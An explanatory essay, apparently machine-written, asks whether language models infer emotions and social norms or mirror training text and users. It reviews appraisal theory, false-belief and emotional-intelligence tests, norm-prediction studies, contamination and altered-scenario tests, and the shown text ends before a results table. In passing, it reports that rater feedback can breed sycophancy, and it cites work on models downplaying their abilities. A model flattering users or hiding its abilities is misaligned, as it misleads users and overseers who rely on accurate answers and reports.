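# Whether AI systems infer emotions and moral norms or mirror them

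## What it means to infer an emotion or a norm, and what it means to mirror one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text. People now ask them how a friend probably feels, whether an email will come across as rude, and what the decent thing to do is. The answers often sound perceptive, but psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how models produce them. A model might work out what a person feels, or what a norm requires, from the facts of the case. Or it might repeat something people have already written, either in its training text or in the message it is answering.

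In an invented example, Ana's rival wins a prize that Ana hoped to win. Ana is probably disappointed, because she didn't get what she wanted. An answer based on the word "wins", which usually appears alongside joy, would be that she is happy. In a second example, a library sign forbids shouting, and a reader shouts to warn others of a fire. The reader has done wrong by the wording of the sign, but the purpose of the rule permits the shout. The library has the rule so that people can read in peace, which nobody can do in a burning building.

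*Inferring* means working out a feeling or a verdict from the facts of a case. The relevant facts are what the person wants and believes when inferring a feeling, and the norm's purpose when inferring a norm. *Mirroring* can mean two things. *Pattern reproduction* means giving the answer that usually goes with similar wording in the training text, without working it out from the facts. *Echoing* means repeating the feeling or opinion the user has just expressed.

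A system could infer without mirroring, or the reverse. Suppose Ana writes to a chatbot, "My rival got the prize. Honestly, I'm relieved." If the chatbot replies that it is so sorry and she must be heartbroken, it is reproducing a pattern, since condolences generally follow news of a lost prize, and ignoring what Ana wrote. If it replies "What a relief that must be!", it is echoing her and departing from the usual pattern, since few people greet a lost prize that way. Neither reply requires any idea of why she is relieved. But suppose Ana had mentioned earlier that the winner must spend a year abroad and that her father is ill. A system that inferred emotions could use this to conclude that she would feel relief, probably with some disappointment, before she said so. The echo is also correct, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that a system inferred her emotion.

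### How an event becomes an emotion

Inferring an emotion requires some account of what emotions depend on. The most relevant account here is appraisal theory, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered in the 1960s. An *appraisal* is a person's assessment of an event against their goals and expectations. In *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013) state the core claim that emotions have a stable link to appraisals, while their link to events varies from person to person. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* gives the example of a traffic jam that enrages a driver with an appointment but doesn't bother one who is in no hurry.

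Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, present appraisals as a series of questions. Does this matter to me? Does it help or block something I want? What caused it? Can anyone control it, and can I? Has somebody broken a social norm? They add that people don't literally ask themselves these questions. Most theorists think that much of the process is automatic and unconscious, and they disagree about whether the order is fixed.

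Ana's case shows what each answer does.

- **Does the event serve her goal?** It blocks it, which so far yields only "bad". Had she come to dread winning, the same announcement would bring relief.
- **Who caused it?** If a juror took a bribe, expect anger. If Ana posted her entry a day late, expect guilt, and if a storm held up the mail, something closer to sorrow.
- **Did she expect it?** Disappointment needs an outcome that falls short of a hope. An Ana who entered on a whim, sure that she would lose, has little to be disappointed about. Before the announcement, while the result is still uncertain, she is in the territory of hope and fear.
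- **Can she change it?** If the rules allow an appeal and she has a good case, anger has somewhere to go. If the decision is final, sadness is likelier.

Here are four of the theoretical profiles of emotions that Ellsworth and Scherer give, reduced to five questions. "Open" means more than one answer fits.

| Question | Joy | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the event help or block a goal? | helps | blocks | blocks | blocks |
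| Who or what caused it? | self or another | another | another or nature | open |
| Can anyone influence it? | yes | yes | open | hardly |
| Can the person influence it? | yes | yes | hardly | hardly |
| Does it fit the person's norms? | yes | no | open | open |

Anger, fear and sadness all start from a blocked goal, so a system that registers only whether an event is good or bad for someone cannot tell them apart. It also has to judge cause and control separately because, as *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) notes, somebody can start a situation and then lose control of it. Work on AI has adopted these questions with small changes. For example, *From Surface to Depth* (2026) scores situations on goal congruence, accountability, future expectancy and coping potential, plus arousal and the action the person feels inclined to take.

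The data support the theory fairly well. In *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis of 309 studies, Yeo and Ong found that 75.0% of the links theorists had predicted were statistically significant. The average correlation was .33, which is respectable for psychology, though any single appraisal leaves most of the variation unexplained. Ellsworth and Scherer report that the main appraisals together classify about 40–50% of emotions correctly. Judgments of blame account for much of the distinction between emotions. In *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, people who recalled anger rated others' responsibility at 5.82 on average and their own at 2.02; for guilt the figures were 1.73 and 5.79. But ratings of others' responsibility were almost as high for disgust (5.75) as for anger, so further appraisals (injustice, importance) are needed to tell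 those two apart.

### Working it out on somebody else's behalf

Appraisal theory describes the person who has the emotion. An observer who wants to know how Ana feels must answer its questions for her, without access to her mind. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, propose that people do this with an intuitive theory, a rough working model of how feelings come about. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a computer model of that intuitive theory and tested it on a British game show. In their example, two players, Arthur and Bella, each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of $100,000. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

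The model works in three steps. First it infers from Arthur's choice what he probably wants and believes, using Bayes' rule:

P(ω | a) ∝ P(a | ω) × P(ω)

Here ω is a possible set of preferences and beliefs, and a is the choice he made. The model gives more weight to sets that would have made that choice more likely. Next it computes the appraisals by comparing the outcome with those preferences and beliefs. Finally it translates the appraisals into 20 emotion words, a step it learned from human observers' judgements.

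Arthur gets no money if both players steal or if he splits and Bella steals. But only in the second case does he lose out by cooperating, and observers then expect him to feel disappointment, envy and contempt. Houlihan and colleagues found that a model had to include Arthur's concern for fairness and for his reputation, as well as his interest in money, to account for the observers' predictions. This model is about as explicit an example of inferring emotions as the literature offers, but Houlihan and colleagues checked it against what observers predicted, not against what the players felt.

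People do not always go through such steps themselves. Moors and colleagues say that a person can compute an appraisal on the spot or retrieve one from memory through a learned association. Ellsworth and Scherer worry that people who read a scenario and name the likely emotion may be reporting a social stereotype. So the human answers that researchers use to grade language models may already reflect a fair amount of learned association and stereotype.

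The appraisal questions can also be used to test machines. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) had several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 3, rate appraisals for people with different emotions. All of them linked emotions to whether an event served a goal. They were unreliable on who was responsible, and Llama 3's ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between emotions. The failure on responsibility is more informative than the success on goals, because the words "joy" and "anger" already imply something good or bad.

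### False beliefs and empathy

Working through the questions for Ana requires *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to predict behaviour from them. Nobody observes another mind directly. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* explains, following the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, that people infer it from what they can see. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) divide the ability into recognising that somebody holds a belief and using that belief to predict what they will do.

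The standard test is the *false-belief task*, which asks what someone will do when they believe something the test-taker knows to be false. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) describes the best-known version. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could pass by pointing to where the marble is. Emotions also depend on what a person believes, even when the belief is false. If a competition's website mistakenly names Ana as the winner for an hour, she will be overjoyed for that hour, even though the jury knows she lost.

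None of this requires the test-taker to feel anything. Schaich Borg and Read distinguish *cognitive empathy*, knowing what another person feels, from *affective empathy*, feeling something in response, and both from the motive to help. Some evidence supports separating the two kinds of empathy, since people can have deficits in one while the other stays intact. Some authors use the word "empathy" only for the emotional kind. Psychologists also use "mirroring" to mean that the observer's brain or body takes on a state that matches the other person's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this resonance was central for Theodor Lipps, who made empathy a category of the human sciences, but some phenomenologists reject it. Echoing requires much less, since a program can return the word "relieved" without any matching inner state. But one definition that Schaich Borg and Read cite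 requires the empathiser to be consciously aware of what the feeling is like, and by that standard a program that feels nothing does not empathise with Ana, however well it describes her evening.

### What people do and what they think one ought to do

A *norm* is a shared standard of what people ought to do in a kind of situation. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) stress in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* that norms can govern behaviour without anyone writing them down. Researchers distinguish beliefs about what most people do (descriptive norms) from beliefs about what others expect one to do (injunctive norms), according to the sustainability institute Hot or Cool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* likewise uses people's expectations to distinguish norms from mere regularities. What most people do often differs from what they think people should do. For example,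 most readers in a library may answer a ringing phone even though most of them say that one shouldn't. Text records both the habit and the disapproval, so a model that relied on frequency could misclassify the habit as permitted.

The shouted warning is right because of what the rule protects and what the fire threatens, whatever a head count or a poll would show. Someone who judges it right for those reasons shows *moral competence*, which means reaching sound moral judgements because of the considerations that make them sound. One way to test for this competence is to change the facts. If a boy in the reading room shouts "Fire!" only because the word comes next in his storybook, the same shout should be judged wrong because there is no danger.

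A rule's purpose doesn't always settle whether breaking the rule is wrong, though. Shouting in an empty library disturbs nobody, but many people would still object that a rule won't survive if everyone makes exceptions for themselves. Inferring a verdict can involve weighing one purpose against another, and careful people may weigh them differently.

Norms also affect emotions. Ellsworth and Scherer include the judgment that a norm was broken among the appraisals, which is why Ana would be angry at a bribed juror but only disappointed by an honest one.

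### Why the training of language models makes the question hard

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. First, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text, largely from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. One common system for splitting text into tokens turns "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so the model does not start with anything like a concept of unhappiness. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and human raters mark which answers they prefer so that further training can make such answers more common. Many newer models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they reply.

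The text used in the first stage of training includes novels, advice columns, court rulings and arguments about manners, in which people have often described how runners-up feel and when to make exceptions to a rule. A model that calls Ana disappointed may have used her goal, or it may have used the words that usually appear near "rival" and "hoped for". Published tests have the same weakness. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that theory-of-mind tasks from earlier studies were probably in the training data of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The later stage can also lead to mirroring, because raters may like to hear their own feelings confirmed, and a model that learns to please them can develop *sycophancy*, which means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

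Still, a simple training task does not prove that the trained model uses a simple process. A model that kept track of what Ana wants would predict the next line of an unfamiliar story about her better than one that did not, so training could in principle reward inference. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar argument against dismissing language models as memorisers.

There are four views on this question. The first is that language models do infer emotions and norms, because they give the right answers in cases they are unlikely to have encountered before. The second is that they reproduce patterns, as shown when a small change to a familiar case should change their answer but doesn't. The third is that understanding emotion and morality requires feeling, so a system that feels nothing doesn't understand them, however many correct answers it gives. The fourth is that inference and imitation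 are not opposites. Its supporters cite simulation theory, the view that people themselves understand others partly by re-creating their states of mind.

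## The view that language models infer emotions and norms

According to the first view, language models have learned to infer what people feel and what they expect of one another. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* contrasts two ways a machine might gain emotional competence. Engineers can train a system on a psychological model of emotion, and they then usually test it on a benchmark that fits its design. Competence can also emerge in a large system that its developers trained for something else. Supporters of the first view think this has happened in language models. They argue that training on text should produce emotional competence, and they cite high scores on tests that psychologists made for people.

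### The argument from prediction

Suppose a story's main character, Ana, dreads winning a prize because of her father's illness. At the ceremony, the announcer reads out her rival's name, and the next sentence begins with "Ana". A program that relied on the usual wording of such scenes would predict that she sighs, while one that kept track of what she wants would predict that she smiles.

Training reduces the total penalty a language model gets for giving low probabilities to the words that actually come next. The standard penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If a story continues with "smiled", a model that gave this word a 10% chance gets a penalty of 2.30, and one that gave it 80% gets 0.22. Norms matter for prediction too, since how other readers in a library react to someone shouting depends on whether there is a fire.

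The argument runs as follows:

1. What characters say and do next depends on what they want, feel and believe, and on what the people around them find acceptable.
2. A model that represented these things would therefore predict some passages better than a model that did not.
3. Training changes a model in ways that improve its predictions.
4. So a trained model represents feelings, beliefs and norms, and uses them when it answers.

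Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but step 4 doesn't follow from them, because a model may not represent something even if doing so would improve its predictions. Training makes many small adjustments, and it can settle on a simpler method that gives most of the improvement. In most stories the person who loses a prize is disappointed, so word associations alone would predict most of them well. Stories like Ana's, where those associations suggest the wrong emotion, may be too rare for training to produce anything more. The argument is a good reason to look for inference in language models, but the evidence has to come from their answers or from measurements of their internal activity.

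*Making sense of transformer success* contains a stronger version, which holds that nobody can interpret sentences with verbs like "think", "believe" and "desire" without theory of mind, and that generating new sentences of this kind therefore requires it too. If that were right, fluent writing about people's minds would show that a model has theory of mind. But the claim assumes that a program must interpret such sentences to write them, which critics of the first view deny.

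### How the claim about theory of mind began

Much of the current debate goes back to 2023, when Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave false-belief tasks to several generations of OpenAI's models. Some tasks resembled the one about Sally's marble. Others described a container with misleading contents, such as a biscuit tin full of buttons, and asked what someone who had seen only the outside would believe was inside. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička et al., 2024) gives scores from what appears to be an early version of this work. The oldest models, davinci-001 and davinci-002, solved 10% of the tasks, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo solved 35%, and GPT-4 solved 90%. Another team had found that GPT-3 scored at most 60% on a variation of the task, while people scored 90–100%.

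*Making sense of transformer success* expresses Kosinski's results as children's ages. GPT-3.5 performed at the level of a child of about three and GPT-4 at the level of a child of about seven, while models below 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) showed no sign of theory of mind. Kosinski, who published the study in a journal in 2024, suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. The improvement is striking, but both sides would expect scores to rise with size, because a bigger model can also store more wording patterns.

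*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. It did badly on *faux pas* tests, which use stories in which somebody says something awkward without meaning to. In a typical story, Helen's party is supposed to be a surprise, but Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells Helen that she was going to wear it to the party. The test-taker has to say whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise.

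This was the only test on which LLaMA2 beat people. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the awkward fact, and found that LLaMA2's lead was illusory, possibly because the model tended to attribute ignorance to everyone. Doing so gives perfect answers on the original stories, because the speaker never knows or remembers the fact. They attributed GPT-4's low score to a reluctance to commit to a conclusion, not to a failure to infer one. The original scores therefore overstated LLaMA2's ability and understated GPT-4's.

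Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, later gave GPT-4 an adult version of the faux pas test, with an added question about how the offended person felt. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy. It also scored about as well as typical adults on a test of hurtful remarks and better on a test of story comprehension, though it hedged in up to 42% of its answers. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote new questions by hand about nested beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 did better than adults at six levels of nesting, and Google's Flan-PaLM came near the adult level overall. Both studies tested models released long before 2026; Holl-Etten and colleagues collected their data in November 2023.

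GPT-4's results are uneven, and emotions are one of its weaker areas. Holl-Etten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Attanasio and colleagues in which GPT-4 got every answer right on an advanced theory-of-mind test but only 65% on a test of attributing emotions. They also cite two studies of GPT-4 on the Hinting Task, which asks what a person is hinting at. It scored about 67% in one and about 100% in the other, by Strachan and colleagues. Such a large gap on one task suggests that prompts and scoring rules strongly affect the results, so a single score may be unreliable.

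### Tests of emotional intelligence

The most direct evidence on emotions comes from *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). In December 2024 and January 2025, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each took five published tests, ten times per test. The comparison group was the people, mostly students, who took the tests when they were first tried out. The models averaged 81% and the people 56%.

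| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the right answers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | the likeliest emotion in a short scenario, or its likeliest cause | appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | the two emotions that a person felt in a longer story | typical signs of each emotion, from theory and data | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | expert judgement | 52% | 78% |
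| GECo Regulation | helpful thoughts after a setback at work | lists of helpful and harmful ways to cope | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | how to handle another person's emotion at work | a theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 had the highest averages, at 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, at 76%. The STEU is the most relevant test here because its answers were derived from appraisals. In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace. Relief fits better than sadness, though stories often link departures with sadness. A test-taker can reach that answer by asking what Alfonso wants.

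The tests reward agreement with experts and theories, so people's score of 56% doesn't mean that they misjudge feelings almost half the time. In GECo Management, for instance, each of five ways to handle a conflict is the right answer in four of the 20 items, so someone who always gave way would score 20%. Models have probably trained on a lot of psychology, including the theories behind these answers. Some of their lead may therefore come from textbook knowledge rather than from working out how the person in a scenario feels.

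The models' training data may also have included the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends items themselves, which are available online. Contamination is unlikely to fully explain the scores, though, because the models scored highest on the GECo Regulation test, whose items are protected by copyright.

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new items and their correct answers for all five tests, a task that is harder to explain by memorised answers. They first told it the correct answers to the items it had missed, and they revised the prompts until the new items had the required form. A group of 434 people compared the 105 new scenarios with the originals and found no close match for 88% of them. Another 467 people took the original and the new tests. Their average scores were nearly identical, at 62% and 63%, and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (a correlation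 of .46).

The averages are nearly identical because large differences between tests cancel out. People got 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM and 69% on the original, while on GEMOK-Blends they got 47% on the new version and 68% on the original. The new STEU had very poor internal consistency (.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against .41 for the original), so its items did not measure one thing. People also found the new scenarios somewhat less varied. The new tests are impressive for a first draft that took few prompts, but ChatGPT-4 had just worked through the originals and could imitate their structure.

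The team's blog post on the study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, treats the models' ability to solve and write such tests as a sign of "a high level of conceptual understanding" and concludes that cognitive empathy appears to be within the models' reach. The paper itself more carefully describes the answers as "consistent with" accurate knowledge about emotions, which is as much as the data support.

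If models infer emotions from appraisals, prompting them to consider the appraisals first might change their answers. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* tested GPT-3.5 on the STEU in three ways: with no context, with the questions it had already answered, and with an instruction to appraise the situation before choosing an emotion. GPT-3.5 did far better than chance, and its performance depended on the prompt, so at least for this older model, the score measured the model and prompt together. A model that needs a cue to consider somebody's goals may have the relevant knowledge without routinely using it.

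### Everyday norms and emotional pictures

The strongest result on norms comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average American rating five times per scenario and averaged its answers.

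GPT-4.5, tested in May 2025, estimated the average ratings with a mean error of 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 people. In August 2025 the researchers tested three more models. The mean error was 0.76 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4, and each model beat at least 98% of the people. GPT-5 was the best at ordering the scenarios, since its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings.

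The grid of behaviours and situations helps the case for inference because it includes unusual combinations. People have written a lot about laughing at job interviews, but probably very little about doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. To rate the unusual combinations correctly, a model must put together what it has learned about the behaviour and the situation separately. It can't just look up a stored verdict, but it may not need to work out what a norm is for. A program could get many ratings right by scoring how acceptable each behaviour generally is and how strict each place generally is, then combining the two scores.

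The comparison with individual people is also less impressive than it sounds, because the people gave their own ratings while the models had to predict the average. Suppose three people rate the appropriateness of singing on a bus at 2, 4 and 6. A program that answers 4 has no error, so it scores better than the people who answered 2 and 6, even though both gave good answers to the question they were asked. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting the norm they perceive, so each rating is an estimate of the shared standard. This reply has some merit, but they agree that a direct comparison would ask people to predict the average too.

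The errors are more informative than the averages. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, presumably because people thought of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 made almost the same mistake. GPT-5 erred in the other direction, so not all newer models make this mistake. But all four models rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated mumbling as bad in general and missed that a low voice is the least disruptive way to talk in a cinema. If so, the models reproduced a pattern where thinking about the norm's purpose would have helped. The researchers call these interpretations speculative. When one model erred on a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction (correlations of .29 to .60), which may reflect similar training text.

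Studies with pictures give a similar but much less detailed result. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, University of Padua, 2025) tested multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Their ratings of the emotional content of visual scenes correlated surprisingly well with people's, although nobody had trained them specifically for the task. A model judging a picture has to pick out what is pleasant or frightening in it. Text-only tests can't show this ability, because they already put the relevant facts into words. Still, the models may have learned from captions and comments, which often describe how an image makes people feel.

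### Newer models and other societies

The 2026 results are more mixed, partly because the tests are harder. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) extended the work to 90 societies, using 150 scenarios and survey answers from 25,422 people. They had tested GPT-5 in the first round and added GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. Each model estimated how people in a named society would rate each scenario.

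All four models underestimated the differences between societies, which on average came out 43% to 49% as large as in the survey. Their estimates of which societies were stricter about a given behaviour were also poor, with average correlations with the survey ranging from .23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to .33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, the answers were closest to the models' own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four. Prompts in local languages helped modestly.

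The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation with the survey was .62 for kissing and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues think that people may write more openly about cultural differences when vulgarity is involved, which would give models more to learn from. This fits pattern reproduction, but it is weak evidence against inference, because a system that inferred norms would still need facts about each society and could get them only from text. A system that reasoned from purposes shared everywhere, such as letting others rest, would also make societies look too similar. The survey has limits as well, since about 70% of the participants were students and the samples did not represent whole countries. Still, the study weakens the broad claim that models know everyday norms, since the 2025 success was with American norms.

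*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares the emotions that people and models predict after somebody breaks a norm. For the person who broke it, people chose shame about 19% of the time and guilt about 22%. Proprietary models came fairly close, choosing shame 13–17% of the time and guilt 19–27%, while open-source models overestimated both. For observers, open-source models predicted too much anger and disgust, and proprietary models predicted too much contempt when the observer was a stranger or a distant acquaintance.

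The models also linked anger, contempt and disgust more closely than people did. A system that detected wrongdoing and then chose among the usual hostile words would blur these emotions in the same way, because blame alone doesn't separate anger from disgust. The study also found that the models' answers varied less than people's, so even a model that matches the typical reaction may miss how much people differ.

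### From a test score to an ability

Reading the bottom line of an optician's chart is evidence of good eyesight only if we assume that the person saw the letters. That assumption is normally right, but someone who had memorised the chart would also pass.

The assumption is reasonable when people take tests of emotional intelligence. People haven't memorized millions of advice columns, so someone who reads a test item about Alfonso most likely thinks about what Alfonso wants. Psychologists can also check whether a test measures more than skill at its own items. In one of Schlegel and colleagues' samples, people who did well on the STEU also tended to do well on GEMOK-Blends, which has a different format (the correlation was .45). A high score therefore suggests that a person will do well in other situations too.

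Extending this inference from humans to a language model requires the further assumption that the model reached its answers by a process like the human one, or at least by one that would also work in cases unlike those in its training text. A high score can't justify this assumption, because the dispute is about what produced the score.

Researchers who study animals have long had the same problem. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recall Morgan's Canon, which recommends explaining an animal's behaviour by simpler mental processes where possible. They credit Kosinski with control trials that excluded some simple tricks, but they want researchers to also test other explanations, such as associative learning, and to build the case gradually from several kinds of evidence. They concede that the canon itself may lack justification.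 Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't make it true, and it isn't obvious which explanation is simpler for a system with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Supporters of the first view can answer that nobody sees another person's thinking either. We credit friends with understanding because of what they say and do, so it seems unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard. But we know that our friends are built like us and learned as we did, neither of which is true of a language model. Schlegel and colleagues offer a more specific reply. They found that items easier for people were also easier for the models (a correlation of .46), so both may use the cues in the text in similar ways. That may be right, but people probably write more, and more consistently, about clear-cut cases, so a system that reproduced patterns would also do better on the same items.

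The same problem affects every result that measures agreement with average human ratings. Averaging over 40 people removes individual quirks and leaves the common judgement. Training on a vast amount of text can have a similar effect, so a program that reproduced the most common judgement should predict averages well without understanding why people make that judgement. A program that inferred feelings and norms would also predict averages well, because most people judge ordinary cases sensibly from the facts. Readers' high ratings of a model's moral advice are also consistent with either kind of program.

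To separate the two programs, a test needs cases where the facts don't support the usual answer, such as the one where Ana dreads winning. A few STEU items come close. Unlike the STEU and the norm surveys, altered-scenario tests systematically pair a familiar case with one that looks almost the same but calls for a different answer.

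## The view that language models reproduce patterns

Supporters of this view accept that language models pass many tests of emotion and belief. They think the models have seen so many similar stories that they can supply the usual ending without working out what anyone in the story wants or believes. Some go further and argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. This stronger claim is better known, but the experiments mostly bear on the first one.

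### The octopus argument

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended the stronger claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call the observable part of language, such as letters on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, because text contains only form.

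"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it gradually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place in the conversation. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus replies with praise, because similar messages usually received praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and has no earlier exchange to copy.

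Until the bear arrives, the octopus could even comfort the islander and make her feel understood. Bender and Koller argue that she supplies the meaning herself, because she assumes a person meant something by the message.

One reply is that developers no longer train models on text alone. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful models also process images, audio or video. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only on form, so it is unclear how much of it applies to these models. Another reply is that the octopus saw far less text than a language model does. Training text includes catapult designs and advice on wild animals, and today's chatbots give sensible answers about bears. Bender and Koller can answer that a larger body of text is still only form, and that chatbots do well on bears because people have written so much about them. The two sides disagree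 about whether enough relations between words can replace contact with the things themselves, and test scores can't settle that question.

The argument also matters less for emotions and beliefs than it seems to. Suppose the octopus reads thousands of messages about people fetching things that someone else has moved. It could learn that people who saw the move go to the new place and people who were away go to the old one, without knowing what a marble or a basket is. It would be predicting actions from facts about who saw what. So a system could fail to learn meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still infer beliefs, and experiments are needed to show whether language models do.

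### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, set him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans generally succeeded only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners unintentionally made tiny movements when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw them. More sums set in the usual way would not have revealed this, because the cue was always there, so Pfungst had to set sums without it.

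Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, suspected something similar in language models. In the standard false-belief stories, the right answer is where the object used to be or the thing named on a misleading label. A model could learn to give that answer whenever a story follows the same pattern. Shapira and colleagues add that people seldom write down the obvious, such as a story about someone who looks for her keys where they actually are, so training text may contain too few such stories for a model to learn from.

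They also warn that a prompt can help too much. An instruction to reason step by step may improve a model's score, but if it reveals the structure of the task, it acts as a cue, as the questioner's movements did.

### Contamination and how to check for it

A more direct shortcut is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks. Shapira and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the oldest of their six datasets. This may be because the models had more chances to train on them, though researchers also write harder tests as models improve.

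Researchers can check for contamination in several ways.

- **Freshly written items.** For Kosinski's study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann also describe a 2024 test by Chen and colleagues, who wrote every item from scratch. GPT-4 beat chance on it but stayed about 10 percentage points below people. Memorised questions therefore can't explain all of GPT-4's success.
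- **Hidden test sets.** Researchers can keep the questions private and publish only the scores. This works until somebody leaks the questions, and it prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Testing a company's model also usually means sending the questions to the company.
- **Rewording.** If a score falls when only the wording changes, the model probably relied on the wording. Van Duijn and colleagues found in 2023 that large models such as GPT-4 passed a well-known test about what one character thinks another believes, but did not always pass reworded versions.
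- **Searching the training data.** This is the most direct check, but few developers publish their data.

A model can pass all these checks and still reproduce a pattern. Shapira and colleagues compare a story about a beer bottle with a wine label to one about a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files". The stories share few words but have the same plot, so a model that had learned the plot could answer questions about both. To detect this, researchers need to change a fact that the answer depends on.

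### A bag of popcorn

An altered-scenario test checks whether a model's answer changes when, and only when, it should. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, started from one of Kosinski's stories, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn, despite the label.

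Three simple systems would answer as follows.

| System | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what Sam can see and know | chocolate | popcorn |
| Gives the usual answer to stories about misleading labels | chocolate | chocolate |
| Always names the real contents | popcorn | popcorn |

A test needs both the opaque and the transparent bag, because the opaque bag alone can't distinguish the first system from the second, and the transparent bag alone can't distinguish the first from the third.

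In February 2023, Ullman tested the latest version of GPT-3.5, which had passed the original stories, on eight altered versions. Four were based on the popcorn story, and four on a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer when completing a sentence about what the character believes or thinks.

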